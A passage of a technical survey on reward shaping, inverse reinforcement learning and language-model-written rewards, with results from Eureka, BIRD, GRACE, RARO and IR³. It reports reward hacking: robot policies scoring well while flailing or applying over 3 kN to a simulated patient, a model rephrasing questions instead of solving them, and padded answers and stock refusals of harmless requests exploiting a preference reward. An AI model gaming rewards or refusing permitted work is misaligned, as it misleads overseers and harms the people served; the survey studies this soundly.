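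FLORA tolerated some noisy demonstrations. In one simulated task, Xu and colleagues measured how well the learned reward ranked good and bad attempts after the objects had moved. The rank correlation stayed above 0.9 when three of the five demonstrations were noisy, but fell to 0.13 when all five were.

The method also assumes that the robot never has to undo progress. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it out a little before trying again, and the shaping reward penalises this. The robot regains the lost reward when it pushes the peg back in, so withdrawing can still be the best choice, but the robot may take longer to learn this.

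### Giving up the guarantee for speed

Invariance helps little when training stops early. In Suay and colleagues' Mario test, agents with the similarity potential finished at 1,268 points after 20,000 episodes, compared with 1,410 for agents that had no demonstrations. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The shaped agents still earned more in total because they learned faster at first, before levelling off near the demonstrator's score.

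Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, argue that potential-based shaping's guarantee of preserving optimal policies can slow learning. In their small example, an agent can move left, move right or grab a flag that lies to its right. With γ = 0.7 and a potential of 0.5 at the flag, the agent earns 0.35 for arriving there. If it leaves without grabbing the flag, it receives a penalty that, after discounting, cancels the 0.35, so an agent that has reached the flag but never grabbed it has learned nothing about which way to go. A direct reward of 0.5 for being at the flag isn't cancelled when the agent leaves, so the agent learns at once that right is better.

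Their relaxed method pays such rewards directly and promises less. The best policy may change, but it must still end in the same set of goal states. The agent earns 1 per step in a goal state and at most Δ elsewhere, where Δ is less than 1. If the original best policy needs t₀ steps to settle in the goal states, it is enough that

γ > Δ^(1/(t₀ − 1)).

With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 100, γ must be above 0.993. This requirement disappears if the agent can take a path along which the shaping reward increases at every step. The agent must also earn 1 per step for as long as it stays at the goal. If the episode instead ended at the goal with a single reward of 1, waiting nearby for 0.5 per step would be worth 5 with γ = 0.9, so the agent would never finish.

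Schubert and colleagues tested a relaxed shaping reward on a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table. They drew up a rough plan by hand, which the robot couldn't follow exactly because its movements were noisy, and rewarded it for being close to the plan and far along it. They trained 40 agents with each method. Some agents trained with the relaxed reward succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes, while none trained with potential-based shaping or no shaping did so after 1,500. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had tuned the potential separately. The relaxed reward also did better in their other pushing and lifting tasks and with a second learning algorithm. It fails if the whole plan is wrong, because it then gives the agent no incentive to explore elsewhere.

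The weaker guarantee is enough for the box, because any push that gets it to the right place will do. It would be useless for the habitual driver, because both roads end at the market and an agent shaped by her trips could take the old road forever without violating the guarantee.

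## What changes when a language model writes the reward?

FLORA's language model wrote a short progress score, which an optimiser then fitted to demonstrations. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write entire rewards as computer programs, usually without any demonstrations. The model receives a description of the task and a list of the quantities the simulator can report, such as an object's position. It then works by trial and error, as most human designers do:

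1. The model writes several candidate rewards.
2. Software checks that each program runs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A formula, a person or another model scores the policies.
5. The model sees the best reward, with notes on how training went, and writes a new batch of revisions.

### Eureka against human experts

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran this loop with GPT-4 on 29 simulated robot tasks. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 rewards, for a total of 400 candidates per task. They compared the best candidate with the shaped reward that the task's creators had written. Eureka's reward did at least as well on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

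The notes in the loop's last step list the value of every reward component at several points during training, so the model can, for example, rescale or replace a component that hardly changes. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Engineers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it kept whichever candidates did best on the same task score used in the final comparison. In *ELEMENTAL*, Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) later ran Eureka with GPT-4o on nine tasks from the same simulator, and it beat the hand-written reward on only one. They measured success at the end of training instead of at the best checkpoint, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Eureka's lead over human designers clearly depends on the set-up.

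Most of Eureka's rewards correlated weakly with the human ones. In a few cases, the correlation was negative and Eureka's policy was still much better. When Eureka started its search from a human reward, the resulting reward beat both the human reward and Eureka's usual one on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. This fits the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, in which people understood hunger and thirst but wrote rewards that made an agent drink forever.

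### Judging behaviour without a formula

Eureka needs a task score, and some tasks don't have one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of winning races while showing good sportsmanship, and argues that writing a score for such a task may be no easier than writing the reward.

A person can do the scoring instead. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote rewards that did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Users could then watch a video of the policy and comment in ordinary language, though in these experiments the researchers wrote the comments themselves. One instruction told a four-legged "ant" to lie down but didn't specify which way up. After one comment, the model rewrote the reward, and the ant lay the right way up under the new policy. Two rounds of comments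 raised the success rate on a cube-stacking task from zero to nearly 100% when the first reward was reasonable, but helped less when it was poor.

Written feedback can also make up for what a score fails to measure. Ma, Liang and colleagues used it to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people its gait beside the one from Eureka's best-scoring reward. A large majority preferred the gait shaped by feedback, although it was slower.

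To save human time, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to observe the policies. Its system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and scores each one. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package gently to a target. Eureka's policy threw it there. An early RDA policy leaned on the package with its torso, so the model rewrote the reward to count forward motion only while both hands were touching the package.

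Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's and 0.25 for policies trained on hand-written dense rewards. Success rates were 42% for RDA, slightly higher for Eureka, and 8% for the hand-written rewards. The instruction-following score favours RDA because the model that rated the policies came from the same company as RDA's own vision-language model.

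In the Gran Turismo system, a model compares the agents in pairs, and a person comments only on the winner of each round. Before training, the system uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to discard rewards that conflict with earlier choices. It produced racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. *REvolve* (2024) relies more on people, scoring driving policies from human feedback.

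### Fourteen methods in one benchmark

These systems used different language models, simulators and training budgets, so their published results can't show which works best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 methods in one program. The paper compared six of them on up to 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, while the sixth, CARD, trained four.

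REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth, HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl. BIRD's version of REvolve used the benchmark's score in place of human feedback. No other method consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices, mostly one at a time, in three of the methods. Only four clearly helped.

| Choice | What it changes |
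|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | Judges each policy at the point in training where it earned the most from its own reward |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the model a summary of the results |
| Task success as the score | Ranks candidates by whether the policy completes the task |
| Four-turn history | Shows the model four turns of the search so far |

Many of the choices that showed no clear benefit came from published methods, and others were the researchers' own ideas. The researchers next tried 24 variations on RDA and kept one, ERA-U, which added five simple choices. A second version, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the *reference reward*, the hand-written reward that comes with each task, instead of by a vision-language model's rating. ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, even with the tasks used for development left out.

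The search improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference rewards. The researchers measured the distance between each reward and its reference after removing any potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference reward didn't predict a higher score either. The search apparently finds rewards that the learning algorithm can use. These rewards may suit only that algorithm, since BIRD trains every method's policies for a given benchmark in the same way.

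### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also rated 257 video clips for whether the policy completed the task and whether it moved naturally. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose, and two raters are too few to represent people in general.

Of 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed their limbs as they moved. To test whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward, so the fault lies at least partly in the reference reward. People wrote that reward, and most of the methods used it to rank their candidates. It has no standard of natural gait like the one a style reward takes from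 recordings of people walking.

The most alarming policy was supposed to scratch a simulated patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, but at one point pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object.

Videos don't reliably reveal such failures, because they don't show force. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on the robot-arm tasks (0.78), but weakly on the assistive tasks (0.36) and HumanoidBench (0.26). Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every score level. Some of the difference may come from flaws in the benchmark score, but a search that relies on this judge will have trouble distinguishing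 good policies from very good ones.

### Reward code inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations can replace both the task description and the score. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour and asks it to write a program that assigns high rewards to the expert examples and low rewards to the random ones. This is IRL in which the learned reward is a program instead of a set of feature weights or a neural network.

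An evolutionary search then improves the program. GRACE keeps a population of 20 programs and scores each with AIRL's classifier formula, which measures how well the reward separates expert states from the others. GRACE is more likely to choose programs with better scores for revision. The language model receives a program's code and the states that the program scored incorrectly, and writes a corrected version. GRACE keeps the best programs and repeats the process. It can also train a policy on the best reward and add that policy's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes that random behaviour never reached.

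Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with two adversarial methods on four simulated running tasks. The table gives the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
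| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

With 10 demonstrations, GRACE beat GAIL on every task. With 200, GAIL and AIRL both beat GRACE on the humanoid, perhaps because a language model has trouble reading the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state. The hand-written true reward gave the best policy on three of the four tasks, though the measure favours it.

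On 20 BabyAI grid-world tasks, GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. GRACE's success rate was higher on 16 tasks and equal on the other four. Part of this advantage may come from the input, because GRACE's programs read a grid that lists each object's type and colour, whereas GAIL's classifier used images. Compared with policies trained on the true sparse reward, policies trained on GRACE's rewards did better on seven tasks, equally well on nine and worse on four.

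### Finding the goal and making it learnable

GRACE had two separate problems with a BabyAI task in which the agent has to open two doors in the right order. One was that it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. Shaping would not fix that reward, because it describes the wrong goal. The remedy is another negative example, in which an agent opens the doors in the wrong order.

In other cases, GRACE found a correct reward but the agent got stuck while training on it. The reward already distinguished right from wrong behaviour, so more examples of each wouldn't have helped. Sapora and colleagues instead showed the language model complete expert trajectories, with the current reward at each step, and asked it to add shaping terms that made the reward rise steadily along each one. With these terms, the agent learned the task quickly.

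Such a reward describes the goal perfectly but gives an untrained agent little guidance, like the unshaped reward in the four-state corridor. So even when IRL correctly infers what the expert wants, the designer may still have to shape the reward.

GRACE uses direct shaping terms, which can change the best policy. One of its programs gives 100 points when the agent faces the target object and 1/(1 + d) points per step otherwise, where d is the distance to the object. An agent that stays beside the object without facing it gets 0.5 points per step, or at most 50 points in a 100-step episode, so it still does better to finish. If success earned only 1 point, staying beside the object would be the better policy.

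A good score on recorded data doesn't show whether either problem remains. GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert states from other states on all the BabyAI tasks, including states not used in the search. But in a task where the agent has to open the door that matches a key, the agent succeeded 35% of the time when trained with GRACE's reward, compared with 79% with the true reward.

### What is left for demonstrations to do

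Saving labour used to be a strong argument for IRL, as it was for Crusher's onboard cost function. In the *ELEMENTAL* tests, Eureka took an average of 68 minutes per task with no engineer involved. The loop has to train dozens of policies, usually in a simulator, and can use a lot of computing. BIRD's humanoid searches took about 24 hours each on one high-end processor. But for a project with a simulator and a trustworthy score, avoiding weeks of hand tuning is no longer much of a reason to collect demonstrations.

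Demonstrations may still set the trade-offs between parts of a reward better than a language model does. In ELEMENTAL, a vision-language model writes the features, and a version of maximum-entropy IRL learns their weights from five demonstrations. Chen and colleagues report that this beat Eureka on eight of nine tasks, by 42.3% on average, while IRL without the model's features failed on most of them. ELEMENTAL still did better than Eureka when they changed the ant task by lowering gravity or making the ant run backwards. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the published rewards for the standard tasks, which would help Eureka less on the altered ones.

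The 42.3% figure includes a task scored as a 100% improvement because Eureka never produced a working program for it, and all the results are the best of three runs. ELEMENTAL also took more than twice as long as Eureka, and its demonstrations came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. A project that needs IRL because it has no reward wouldn't have such policies to record demonstrations from.

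Automated reward design also leaves open how to judge success when no score captures what people want. People can watch a video and comment on a gait that looks wrong, which takes less effort than demonstrating the task, but a video doesn't show how much force is applied to a patient's arm. If a caregiver demonstrated the task with force sensors attached, the recordings would show how gently people do it, even if nobody had thought to mention force. A designer who did think of force could add a penalty for it in one line of code.

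## Which kind of reward works better for training language models?

A language model can also be the agent that learns from a reward. The state is the user's prompt plus the text the model has written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The dynamics are trivial because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Demonstrations are expert answers or worked solutions, and researchers call behavioural cloning on them *supervised fine-tuning*.

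A hand-designed reward is usually a short program that checks the final answer or the format. For a maths problem, it might give 1 if the last number matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse because the model may write hundreds of tokens before it gets any feedback. Shaping means giving credit for intermediate steps.

Many chatbots also train on a *preference reward model*, a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. This reward is learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations, so its successes and failures are only indirect evidence about IRL.

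### Why answer checks took the lead

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on maths and programming problems. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, according to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*. In its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company says it used fixed rules for these tasks because a reward assigned by another model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, since the policy may find shortcuts to a high score.

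A learned reward becomes less accurate during long training. It is most accurate on text like its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that text and towards whatever the reward overrates. A program that checks a numerical answer against the correct one doesn't have this problem, although it gives full reward for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

DeepSeek did use learned rewards where it could not check outputs with rules. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), R1 first learned to reason with rule-based rewards only. A later stage added preference reward models for helpfulness and safety, which was feasible, in the survey's view, only because the model already reasoned well. *DeepSeek-R1* does not resolve how to handle tasks for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

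### Credit for progress through a solution

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate this change, a second policy, the *prover*, finishes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before the step and 50% after, the step earns a reward of 0.2, even if the solution later goes wrong. To save computing, they train a network to predict these success rates.

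The credit is a change in potential, where the potential Φ is the prover's success rate and γ = 1. Setlur and colleagues cite the potential functions of Ng, Harada and Russell. Over a whole solution, the credits would add up to the final answer's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the prover's chance of success at the start.

However, their training rule doesn't add up the credits. It scores each step by

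Q(s, a) + αA(s, a),

where Q is the model's own chance of success after the step, A is the progress from that step alone, and α is a weight. A step that lowers the prover's chances can't earn the loss back later, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply.

Suppose a problem can be solved by algebra or by trial and error. With enough training, the model could succeed every time with algebra and 90% of the time with trial and error. The prover succeeds 10% of the time with algebra and 60% with trial and error, and picks each half the time, so its success rate before choosing is 35%. With α = 3, algebra scores 1 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.35) = 0.25, and trial and error scores 0.9 + 3 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 1.65. The rule therefore scores the worse approach higher. Adding up the credits to the end of the solution would give 2.95 for algebra and 2.55 for trial and error, which ranks them correctly.

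The choice of prover therefore matters. If the model acts as its own prover, the update differs only in size from the one produced by the answer check alone. A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost any point in a solution. For example, a step may raise the chance of success in a single attempt from 10% to 30%. For a prover that gets four attempts and keeps the best, the chance rises from 34% to 76%, so the step scores 0.42. With 32 attempts, it rises from 97% to almost 100%, and the step scores only 0.03. When Setlur and colleagues used such scores to search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

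They also tried setting the reward to a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The model then only rephrased the question and never solved it, much like the soccer robot that stayed beside the ball.

Setlur and colleagues added the progress reward to the final-answer reward when training models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. These models became over 7% more accurate on competition maths than models trained with the final-answer reward alone, and they learned about six times as efficiently. Earlier automated step rewards had added only 1–2%. The method still needs the answer check, both for training and for measuring the prover's success.

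Relying on learned step scores alone is riskier. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that summing the scores, the usual method, made training collapse at the start. A sum can reward padding. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, two more easy steps at 0.9 raise the total from 2.0 to 3.8 without fixing the bad one. Cheng and colleagues instead used the minimum, which stays at 0.2. On three base models, using the minimum worked about as well as programmed rewards. Adding a tenth as much programmed reward reduced reward hacking further and gave their best model, which averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

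Researchers can also get progress scores from a general-purpose language model. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses the probabilities the model assigns to every possible grade, not just the grade it picks. Used as a dense reward, these scores made learning more sample-efficient in robotics and maths.

### Learning a reward from expert answers

Many tasks have plenty of expert examples but no answer key. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning on those examples, so an IRL method has to beat that baseline.

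Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to language. For each expert token, their version minimises

−log π(a|s) + λ(log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′))².

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which is all that remains when λ = 0. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the model's probabilities, in the form Cao and colleagues derived. Penalising the square of this reward links each token's probability to the value of the text that follows.

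On maths, summarisation and translation, the method did slightly better than fine-tuning and produced more varied text. Wulfmeier and colleagues didn't train a model on a programmed reward for comparison. In a version that also trained on some of the model's own outputs, the recovered rewards had a rank correlation with quality of up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for maths. The quality measures for summaries and translations count overlap with human-written text, which favours a reward learned from such text. The maths measure counts only the final number, which may have little effect on a reward spread over the whole solution.

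*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward directly. Its method, RARO, is a form of adversarial imitation in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer beside an expert's and tries to pick the expert's. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead.

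The critic can also declare a tie, which gives both roles partial credit. Without this option or an expert answer to compare with, the reward would become noise once the policy became good, much as GAIL's classifier stops being informative. A store of old answers also keeps the critic from forgetting earlier mistakes.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a check | RARO | Programmed check |
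|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | Not possible |

The first four rows give accuracy. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and the gap between RARO and the programmed check is small enough to be due to chance. On DeepMath, a collection of harder problems, the check led by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy favours the check because the researchers used it to both train and score the model, but users also want correct answers from a maths model.

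RARO's clearest advantage was in poetry. The last row shows how often GPT-5, used as a judge, preferred the model's poem to the expert's. RARO's poems won four times as often as those from fine-tuning, though they still lost most comparisons. The result depends on GPT-5's preferences, but the poems were judged on literary quality and adherence to the prompt, not similarity to the expert's poem.

RARO's success also depends on details of its design. On DeepMath with the smallest model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison and to 35.4% without the store of old answers, which is about the same as fine-tuning.

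### Rewards for the reasoning itself

RARO's critic scores finished answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapt AIRL to learn a reward for the reasoning as well. A classifier scores the expert's reasoning and the model's at either the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. They tested three models on three datasets and compared the results with those from fine-tuning and from a programmed reward for the right answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

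| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward, last token | Learned reward, every token | Programmed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

Across all three datasets, which also covered medical and general science questions, the best learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The programmed check beat every learned reward in all nine cases. It led the best one by 1 to 5 points, though some of these gaps are within the margin of error.

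Scoring every token often made training unstable, although it should help the model learn which steps were good. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the classifier's mistakes, which affect the policy more when every token has its own score. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy didn't.

The method also includes something close to an answer check, labelling the model's own solutions as good if their final answer matches the expert's and bad otherwise. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy was 56% with this labelling and 31% without it. Without the labelling, the classifier could tell the model's solutions from the expert's by style, which is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is right. The same labelling would be hard to apply to essays, because two good essays rarely match.

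Still, the learned reward, unlike a check against an answer key, can judge solutions to a problem whose answer nobody has supplied. When each model wrote 16 solutions to every problem, picking the one with the highest learned reward was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, usually by a few points.

All these head-to-head tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters that hadn't been trained to reason. They support using programmed checks for maths at that scale, but the gap could be larger or smaller for the much bigger models now in use.

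### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also use a trained language model as the demonstrator. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after training with a preference reward model, and try to recover the reward that caused the change. They assume that training multiplied each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. So if one answer became four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by log 8, or about 2.1, when the training penalty for changing the model has a weight of 1.

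A network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. Beigi and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the learned reward, the kind of retraining test that McKinney and colleagues had called for.

They compared it with imitation (fine-tuning on the trained model's answers) and with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without learning a separate reward. DPO usually relies on human choices, but here they treated the trained model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected.

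| Training method | Score on the preference reward | Wins against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Preference reward | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The reconstructed reward recovered 94% of the improvement from the original training, compared with 68% for imitation and 99% for DPO. Part of its lead over imitation may come from extra data, since imitation didn't use the original model's answers. The method needs those answers from before training, and ordinary human demonstrations have no equivalent, so it doesn't transfer directly to them. The experiment didn't include a programmed reward.

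DPO gives the slightly better copy, but it leaves no separate reward to inspect. Beigi and colleagues split their reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers known to exploit the preference reward, such as padded answers and stock refusals. Penalising those features cut the trained model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Finding the features took roughly 100 to 500 examples of each problem, so the method requires someone to have already noticed the bad behaviour.
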